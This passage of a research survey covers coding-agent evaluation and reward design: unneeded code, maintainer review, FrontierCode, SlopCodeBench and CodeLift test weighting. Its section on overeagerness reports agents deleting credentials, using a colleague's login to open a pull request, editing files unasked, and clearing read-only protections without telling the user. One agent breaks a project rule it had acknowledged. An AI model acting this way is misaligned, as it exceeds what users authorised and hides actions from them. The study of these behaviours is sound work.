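Under the stricter check, the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. Twelve models fall significantly below the developers, and none is above them. But the check favours developers by design, because it counts a behaviour change as needed only if the developer's patch makes the same change, which is always true of the developer's own changes. If an issue doesn't say how to handle invalid input, an agent that raises an error where the developer returned None loses credit for a reasonable decision. When any behaviour change counts as needed, as in the last row, the agents are slightly ahead again. The data don't settle whether agents over-edit more than developers, but they show that agents often change behaviour that the developer left alone.

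Removing any one of the unneeded units would not change a binary reward based on these tests. But the study includes only successful attempts, so it can't show whether such code makes a patch more likely to pass.

The grading has other weak points. The program removes units one at a time, so if two guards protect against the same error, each looks unneeded even though the patch needs one of them. Language models wrote the scripts and labelled the steps, and no human has yet judged whether a reviewer would remove the code. In an independent check that supports the measure, unneeded units were more likely than others to lie outside every function the developer had touched, and necessity predicted this much better than unit size did.

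### When agents write it

Goel and colleagues found that little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging, although they had predicted before the study that much of the unneeded material would be. The harness could have cleaned up such leftovers before submission. Of the 3,987 unneeded code units, 154, or 4%, came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised it produced another 11%. Across all kinds of units, 26% came from debugging steps, but nearly all of these were regression tests that the agent wrote before the fix. The researchers decided to treat code separately after a pilot showed how many of the extra edits were tests.

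Most of the unneeded code was already in the patch when the agent's own tests first all passed, so later polishing does not explain it either. In 3,031 rollouts, the agent kept editing after that point. The earlier patches from these rollouts still passed the benchmark's tests 97.3% of the time, but their code necessity under the stricter check was only slightly higher than that of the final patches, at 0.710 compared with 0.700.

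Models with similar resolve rates can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code units per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4% and left 1.23. Across all 18 models, resolve rate and code necessity were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In Luo and colleagues' study, higher-ranked systems did write larger patches, but those systems differed in their harnesses as well as their models.

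### Longer tasks

DeepSWE tasks ask for new features rather than bug fixes, and a typical patch has about six times as many units as one in SWE-bench Verified. Code makes up 58% of the extra edits, and tests only 26%. Code necessity is lower than on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. No model is significantly better than the developers, and two are significantly worse. Only about 4% of the unneeded code comes from debugging, as on SWE-bench Verified.

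On these tasks, more capable models tend to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between resolve rate and code necessity is −0.59, and it remains at −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model solved. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 68.1% of the tasks and had a code necessity of 0.767, while Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 49.6% and had a code necessity of 0.866.

This may not mean that better models pad their patches. The researchers did not run their behaviour scripts on DeepSWE, so the code counted as unneeded there includes any requested behaviour that the tests don't cover. A model could therefore score lower because it implements more of a feature request. The problem is even clearer on a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the tests require only about half of the developers' code. The two models that the researchers tried there scored about 11 points above the developers,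 but the comparison is weak evidence about over-editing because so much of the code in the reference patches is untested.

### Removing the extra code afterwards

Attempts to trim finished patches show how hard it is to identify unneeded code. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their own patches and drop whatever they could not justify. About 66% of the code they dropped was unneeded according to the stricter check, but they found only 36% of all the unneeded code. The researchers also tried removing every unit that could be deleted without breaking the agent's own tests or the project's existing ones. This caught 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer resolved the task. They could use this method on only 2,495 patches because the others had no usable test command or failed a preliminary check.

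For their tool RECAP, Luo and colleagues trained a separate 27-billion-parameter model to shorten patches. It learned from 5,540 examples, most of them pairs of a long patch and a shorter one for the same change. Applying RECAP to the output of four agent systems cut the patches' average excess over the developers' changes from 242% to 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model given only a prompt, also shortened the patches but lost between 29 and 44 resolved tasks per system.

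RECAP can also run the tests on the shortened patch and keep the original if they fail. In this mode, each of the four systems resolved 23 to 42 more tasks than before. These gains depend on the benchmark's tests, which a user fixing a new bug would not have. When RECAP didn't run the tests, the shortened patches added about 40% fewer net lines than the developers' patches. Some of the missing lines may have handled cases that the tests don't check.

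### Unrequested actions on the machine

Analyses of patches miss actions that don't appear in the submitted code, such as the deletion of credentials described earlier. That example comes from OverEager-Gen, a benchmark Qu and colleagues built to measure how often agents go beyond what the user authorised during an ordinary task.

Each scenario contains a harmless request, a set of files and several traps. A trap is a condition that a program can check after the run, such as a certain file being gone. Before accepting a scenario, the team tests it with three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. The overeager script must trigger every trap that the cautious one does and at least one more. It must also be possible to finish the task without triggering any trap. During a real run, the system records shell commands, the agent's internal file operations and the state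 of the files before and after. It then uses fixed rules, not a language model, to determine whether a trap was triggered.

While building the benchmark, the team found that the wording of the request affected the result. If the prompt states what the agent may and may not touch, the agent no longer has to infer the limits, and the test measures whether it follows instructions. The team therefore wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differ only in a paragraph setting out the scope of the user's consent, and ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three different models:

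| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the limits stated | Overeager runs without them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Only the paragraph changed, so removing it caused the increase. The size of the increase is less certain. The 17.1% is 13 of 76 runs, on scenarios the team selected by hand. In another set of runs, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the paragraph was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. When the team also varied the wording, files, distractions and traps at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Qu and colleagues describe the larger figure as an upper bound.

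The harness affected overeagerness more than the model did. On the full set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. OpenHands asks the user before it continues, which the team credits for its low rate. Despite this caution, it completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The harness had far less effect on unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues compared patches by three models in Claude Code and Copilot CLI, average code necessity was 0.926 in one harness and 0.923 in the other.

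Some of the overeagerness rates are probably too high. A human reviewed 50 runs and found that the rules caught every overeager action, but 24% of their alarms were false. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a file can change after the agent checks it but before the agent acts. That type was also among the most frequent sources of alarms in most of the configurations tested.

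### Continuing real sessions

An agent may behave differently if it recognises an artificial test, so *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from recordings of real work. The researchers took 100 sessions from a public collection in which developers had used Claude Code on their own projects. A language model chooses a natural stopping point in each session. The agent under test then carries on from there for up to three more exchanges, while another model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tool outputs. A judge model assesses only what happens after the recording ends. The researchers tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

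A judge model found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. When it had to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, it preferred the continuation to another real session 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original recordings and 29% for audits that the auditor had invented from scratch. In five of the 900 audits, the agent said something that might have indicated suspicion of a test, but it never stated outright that it was being tested.

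In the first situation, the agent can't upload its work because the user's login fails, but a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. These rates may be too low, because in some audits the agent never came across the colleague's login details. DeepSeek V4 Pro used them most often. In one session it reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway and opened a pull request in the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected, it used the colleague's account again to close the pull request.

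In the second situation, the user only asks questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31% of audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. One user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the program fail. The model agreed with the criticism and edited three files, adding a change nobody had mentioned. Not all of these edits affected a program. A human reviewer who didn't count changes to comments or documentation would have accepted only about 55% of the alarms.

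The third situation, in which the agent needs to edit a read-only file to build a feature, produced by far the highest rates. The agent removed the protection or got around it in between 87% and 94% of audits. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, found that someone had locked a file with a special system flag, recognised that this was why its first attempt had failed, cleared the flag and never told the user.

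An agent could reasonably take a read-only file for a mistake in the settings, so such an action is not clearly overeager. The researchers therefore repeated the audits with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13% of audits. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. Most of the original behaviour therefore depended on what the agent had been told, as in the consent experiment by Qu and colleagues.

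These percentages describe situations designed to tempt the agent, not everyday use. A second judge scored from 1 to 10 how far each agent exceeded the user's mandate. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. The auditor and judges were all DeepSeek V4 Flash, which comes from the same developer as one of the tested agents.

### Finished models and undisclosed rewards

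None of these studies can show that a binary reward caused the behaviour, because they compare finished models and most developers don't disclose the rewards they used. The high rate of unneeded code in the three Gemini Flash models suggests that something in their development contributes to it, but that could be the pretraining data, the solutions the models imitated or the reward. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* quotes Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, suggesting that the model's excessive proactiveness comes from training on long tasks. Moonshot presents this as speculation and doesn't attribute the behaviour to the reward in particular.

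The experiments that isolated a single variable changed either the prompt or the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Its training was the same in both, so the reward alone can't explain the difference, though it may have influenced how the model responds to each harness.

At least one system in the patch-size comparison, Together AI's DeepSWE model, has a published binary reward. According to Luo and colleagues, it changed 70% more lines than the developers did, well below the median excess of 122%. DeepSWE is a single system with its own base model and harness, so this result doesn't show that binary rewards are harmless either. To measure the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train the same starting model twice on the same tasks and change only the grader.

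## Observed reviews by maintainers and repeated editing

Deleting parts of a patch shows which lines are needed to pass the tests, but not whether the project's maintainers would accept the patch. They read each pull request and either merge it or ask for changes.

### An early comparison

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared how often a coding agent's work passed tests with how often it was ready to merge. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent had no access to the developers' tests and passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

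Four of the 15 pull requests passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One didn't implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that the four needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work each. Pull requests that failed the tests had most of these faults at similar rates, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

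One task shows what the extra code can look like. The issue asked for a function that cuts a section out of a string without splitting emoji. The developer's version has no type checks, while the agent's begins with three that raise an error if an argument has the wrong type. The agent's function also returns an empty string if the number of characters is zero, but that number is never zero because the function calculates it by adding one to the length of a list. None of these guards changes the result for valid input.

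The comparison covered four passing patches from one model, so it could only suggest a problem. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

### Blind review by maintainers

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also received 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from humans.

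The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches.

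Maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so some of the rejections must be a matter of taste. To find out how much this mattered, METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any patch above that mark as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so disagreements over finishing touches don't explain the gap.

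Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, but they also rejected patches that passed the tests yet broke other code or didn't properly solve the issue. A reward for tidy code would not address those failures, which require better tests. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

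METR favoured the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files from the patches by hand. Such files accounted for some of the largest patches in Luo and colleagues' comparison. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. They were also at a disadvantage if a maintainer recognised a human patch that was already part of the project. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the faults.

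The choice of benchmark is another weakness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions. But a model that had memorized the developer's fix would probably do better in maintainer review as well as on the tests, so contamination is unlikely to have created the gap between the two.

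It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing. Across the five models, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't state of the art on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. Newer models may do better than any of these five.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grade

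Maintainers can't review every patch from every new model, let alone the thousands of rollouts in a training run. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, whose maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The prompts are about a third as long as those of SWE-bench Pro. They include the project's guidelines on testing and style but leave the agent to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

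The grader checks a patch in several ways:

| What it checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The requested behaviour | It runs tests on the patched code. On open-ended tasks, a model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names the agent chose |
| Existing behaviour, build and style | It runs commands, which must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | It runs them on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail |
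| Scope | It compares the patch with limits on which files may change and how many lines. A model may also check that an edit stays inside a certain function |
| Code quality | A model reads the patch against a written instruction and gives it a score, which must reach a threshold |

The check on the agent's own tests catches those that look useful but would pass even with the bug present. Goel and colleagues counted all test edits as extra, but here the guidelines can call for tests, which makes them part of the requested work.

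Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a lesser mark of quality. Let bⱼ be 1 if the patch meets blocker j and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be 1 if it meets rubric item i, which has weight wᵢ. As a share of the available weight, the score is

score = (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₖ) × (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

This has the same form as a quality-graded reward with a gate, but the gate covers more than tests. A patch that works can still score zero because it changes too many files.

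One task, in a C++ project, is to add a helper function called LOG_WARNING and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so testing it wouldn't reveal the difference. The two versions would behave differently only if somebody later changed where the helper sends its messages. The maintainer had made sending the whole message through the helper a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

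Another maintainer might have accepted that patch with a comment. METR's 68% baseline shows how much such decisions can vary, and a written rubric turns one person's decision into a fixed rule. Lu and colleagues try to catch bad rules before a task enters the benchmark. The task's author must try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread out.

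Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. That figure comes from their own analysis. Cognition has no plans to publish the tasks, because models could then train on them, so outsiders have little to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for example, gives results for a revised version of the benchmark but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, any run that used the internet unfairly, for instance to look up the solution, scores zero in this version.

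### Higher standards, lower scores

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In October the company replaced it with a harder version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores, each at the model's best reasoning effort:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
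|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A patch that passes every blocker can still lose points on quality, so a score of 45.5% isn't the share of patches that maintainers would merge, and the share that passes every blocker may be higher. The scores also don't separate points lost to poor style from points lost to code that doesn't work.

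The tasks and the standards both changed between the versions. Reference solutions now modify 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and tasks include 43% more blockers. Extra blockers alone can lower scores considerably, even if an agent's work is no worse. An agent that satisfies each blocker with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would satisfy all of them 48% of the time with seven blockers but only 35% of the time with ten.

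Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Missing the second bug is the opposite fault to over-editing, but fixing it can be mistaken for over-editing. If the tests cover only the first bug, a deletion test like that of Goel and colleagues would label the second fix unneeded, and a strict penalty on patch size would discourage it.

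The new version also gives reason to doubt developers' patches as a standard. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers had often found overlooked edge cases in the merged change, and in one project an automated audit found a security hole. Studies that measure an agent's patch against the developer's are therefore using a standard that can have such faults.

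Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. According to its *Research* page, the company trains its own models for software engineering, including SWE-2 in the table. Even so, SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models to sixth in the new version. Its loss of 26 points might mean that Cognition had tuned it, deliberately or not, to the kind of task in the older version. But Kimi K3 lost just as much, so the drop is weak evidence of that.

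### Agents that extend their own code

All these reviews cover one patch at a time, but a clumsy patch may do most of its harm later, when somebody has to build on it. Most benchmarks don't test for this because every task starts from a repository that humans wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code.

The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go,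 Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules into every function then has to rewrite much of its code.

The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complicated. Each function f gets a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Then

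erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. A new feature needs ten more branches and 44 more lines. If the agent adds them all to the large function, that function's mass rises to 360 and erosion to 0.78. If it writes two new functions of equal size instead, erosion falls to 0.56. However, the measure jumps when a function's complexity rises from 10 to 11, because its whole mass then counts toward erosion.

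The second measure is verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines

A program finds duplicates by comparing the structure of the code, and finds wasteful lines with 137 hand-written patterns. Typical examples are a loop that rebuilds a list where a built-in filter would work, a variable used only once, and a defensive check for an empty list in every pass through a loop. A line counts once even if it matches several patterns.

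### How the code changes over time

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of all checkpoints. That figure is low partly because each checkpoint repeats the tests from all earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make later checkpoints fail. But agents also did worse on new work. They passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows directly, at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

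The study doesn't establish that the worsening code caused the pass rate to fall. Later specifications may be harder, and a larger program takes longer to read even if it is well written. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some agents a clean reference program before the last checkpoint and letting others continue with their own code. Orlanski and colleagues avoid swapping in reference code because they want the effects of early decisions to carry through to the end.

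The results also don't show that reinforcement learning makes models write worse and worse code. The model's weights stay the same throughout a run. Only the program changes, as the agent reads its own earlier shortcuts and adds to them. A bad habit could also build up in a model if training repeatedly rewarded it, but detecting that would require comparing how checkpoints saved at different points in training perform on the same tasks.

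The benchmark suggests that training could also reward code based on later extensions of the same program. An agent that wrote tangled functions would then lose some reward if they made the program harder to extend.

To see whether this decline is normal in software, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in those repositories. The human-written code also got worse over its history, but less often and by smaller amounts. Per checkpoint, verbosity grew 6.6 times as fast in the agents' code, and erosion grew 5 times as fast.

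The comparison of verbosity is biased against the agents because the researchers based some of the patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write. A similar list based on wasteful code by humans might have narrowed the difference. Erosion doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on complexity and length. But both measures compare small programs that an agent wrote in a few sessions with established projects, and a checkpoint isn't the same unit of work as a step in a project's history. The multiples for growth are therefore less reliable than the finding that agents' code declines more often.

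### Better instructions and newer models

Prompts that asked for good code reduced initial verbosity by up to 34.8% and initial erosion by up to 62.3%. After that, the code declined as fast as it did without those prompts, by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

Newer models write less verbose code, but their structure hasn't improved as clearly. These figures come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page as it stood in November 2026. They are averages over all checkpoints that the agent reached:

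| Model | Effort setting | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

At the extra-high setting, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is half that of GPT-5.5, but its erosion is slightly higher, and it passes only three more of the 196 checkpoints. Because these are averages, they don't show whether the newer models' code declines more slowly or starts out cleaner.

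The two rows for Claude Opus 5.5 use the same version of Claude Code but different effort settings. With more effort, erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and verbosity from 0.35 to 0.24, while the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. The model passed 25 checkpoints instead of 28, a difference that could be due to chance. A binary reward based on these tests would have scored the two settings about equally.

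## Experiments with partial credit for tests

Several teams have run training experiments that mainly vary how test results determine the reward. So far, their results conflict on whether partial credit for passing some of the tests leads a model to solve more tasks.

### Pass-rate rewards on single programs

The most direct comparison comes from *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. Its tasks are competition-style problems, which the model answers with one self-contained Python program. The researchers trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems, using a binary reward in one run and the pass rate in another, with all other settings the same. For one model they repeated the comparison with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the mean of the others, as Song and colleagues do. They then tested every model on 403 new problems:

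| Model | Algorithm | Solved in one attempt: binary | Solved in one attempt: pass rate | Solved within 16 attempts: binary | Solved within 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

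With one attempt per problem, the two rewards gave almost the same results except on Qwen3-4B, where the pass-rate reward scored 2.2 points lower. With 16 attempts, the binary reward scored higher in all four comparisons. The study doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be chance, but they show no sign of a lasting benefit from partial credit. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under the pass-rate reward, but the binary run caught up. By the end, 97% of the training problems were solvable in both runs or in neither.

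The researchers also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model. With the plain binary reward, it had solved 40.6% of the problems in one attempt and 57.6% within 16. They first gave harder tests more weight, judging difficulty by how often solutions from three models passed each test. The model trained this way solved 40.4% in one attempt and 55.3% within 16. They also tried using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 of 768 training steps and then switching to a binary reward, which gave 40.6% and 57.8%.

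### Why a higher pass rate can mislead

The researchers ruled out one reason a pass-rate reward might fail to help, which is that tests could tend to pass or fail together and make the reward nearly binary. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different values. The reward distinguished between failed attempts, but often in an unhelpful way.

One experiment used 392 problems on which every attempt in the group had failed at least one test. For each problem, the researchers obtained a correct solution from a stronger model, made one small training update based on the group's pass rates, and checked whether the update made the correct solution more likely. Overall, it made almost no difference. The updates from individual failed attempts often pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out. When the researchers added a rewritten correct solution to the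 group, the same kind of update clearly made the correct solution more likely.

In one problem, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplies all the numbers together and then divides by each one. The product is so large that the program eventually times out, but it passes 84% of the tests first. Another attempt uses a sound method but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward is higher for the slow program, although the other one is closer to a correct solution.

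The researchers had a language model sort the failed attempts into near misses and dead ends. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both, and in 36% of those the best dead end had a higher pass rate than the best near miss. In 57% of all 392 groups, training would have reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging a near miss. The 57% figure depends heavily on the judge, falling to between 22% and 27% when GPT-5.4 sorted the attempts. The 36% figure was more stable, ranging from 29% to 37% across judges and prompts.

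### Pass rates in a repository

Pass-rate rewards have another problem in repositories, where most tests are pass-to-pass tests. These already pass before any change, so an agent that does nothing earns most of the reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 4,455 issues from Python projects with the raw pass rate as the reward. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified dropped below its starting level and stayed there, and they ended the run after about 50 steps.

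The team traced this to the balance between rewards for progress and penalties for breaking existing behaviour. On the same set of patches, the average penalty was 3.7 times the average reward. In the run itself, 58% of the positive credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, and the agent was learning that it was safer not to attempt a fix.

Mehta and colleagues get around this by using the pass-to-pass tests as a gate. Xu and colleagues instead change how much each test counts.

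### How CodeLift weights the tests

The CodeLift method begins once all the rollouts on an issue have finished. The grader runs every required test on every final patch and records the results in a grid, with one row per patch and one column per test. It then merges tests that pass and fail on the same patches. Such tests probably check the same behaviour, so they count as one. It also merges patches that pass the same tests, so that a mistake doesn't count for more just because several rollouts made it.

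For each group of tests g, let d(g) be the share of patch groups that fail it. The weight of the test group is

w(g) = d(g) / (sum of d over all test groups)

and a patch's score is the sum of the weights of the test groups it passes. Tests that few patch groups pass therefore count most, and tests that every patch passes count for nothing.

Suppose an issue has 20 tests. One hard test checks the requested fix, four check how the program parses dates, one checks an error message, and every patch passes the other 14. Four rollouts produce these patches:

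| Patch | Hard test | Date tests (4) | Message test | Other tests (14) | Pass rate | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: makes the fix but breaks date parsing | pass | fail | pass | pass | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B: changes nothing that matters | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C: breaks the error message | fail | pass | fail | pass | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| D: breaks date parsing | fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.75 | 0.17 |
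| *Weight in CodeLift* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | | |

Three of the four patches fail the hard test, two fail the date tests and one fails the message test, which gives weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A binary reward would give all four patches 0, so the group would provide no training signal. The pass rate ranks patch B first, although it does nothing. CodeLift ranks patch A first, and A is the only patch that makes the requested fix. Compared with the mean of the other three patches, A has an advantage of −0.07 under the pass rate and +0.33 under CodeLift.

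The weights depend on which patches the agent happens to produce. If a fifth patch had a syntax error and failed all 20 tests, the 14 easy tests would distinguish it from the other four and gain some weight. But they would be weighted as a single group, so they would receive only 10% of the total weight, although they make up 70% of the pass rate. The weights also change during training, unlike the earlier study's difficulty weights, which stayed fixed. A test's weight drops to zero once every patch passes it and rises again if a later patch fails it.

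CodeLift also gives credit within a rollout. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the harness saves a snapshot of the code, which the grader later scores with the same weights. The steps leading up to a snapshot get credit based on its score rather than the final patch's. In one rollout, the agent had to make NumPy parse version numbers such as 10.0.1. It made a small change that passed all eight tests, then rewrote the whole pattern and broke five of them. If only the final patch were scored, every step would get an advantage of −0.52. With snapshots, the steps that produced the small change get +0.14, and only the rewrite gets −0.52.

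### How much CodeLift helps

Xu and colleagues compared CodeLift with a binary reward and several improved forms of the pass rate. These are the shares of issues solved in one attempt on SWE-bench Verified and on the 266 Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, which usually require more complex changes:

| Reward | Verified | Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Binary | 34.6% | 16.5% |
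| Harmonic mean of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass rates | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| The same, with snapshots | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| PR-VeRPO, which reweights tests by how often current patches pass them | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| CodeLift without snapshots | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift | 38.3% | 20.2% |

CodeLift gains 3.7 points over the binary reward on Verified and 3.6 on Pro. Most of the gain on Verified comes from the snapshots, since the new weights alone add only 1.2 points. On Pro, the weights add 3.3 points and the snapshots 0.3, but PR-VeRPO comes within a point of CodeLift there.

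The team gives a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.3 points for the gain on Verified. The interval reflects variation between issues, not between training runs, and the team trained each method only once. Late in training, the binary run's score varied between 30.4% and 35.0% across checkpoints, a wider range than the gain. CodeLift's score stayed between 35.8% and 36.2% over the same period, so it leads whichever late checkpoints are compared, but a second run could still turn out differently.

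A further experiment, with the model Qwen3-Coder and a different set of training issues, gave a similar result. CodeLift raised the share of Verified issues solved within four attempts by 2.2 percentage points over the binary reward with RLOO, and by 4.4 points with GRPO's formula. However, the method requires the grader to test an average of 2.35 extra snapshots per rollout.

### Partial credit for code that compiles

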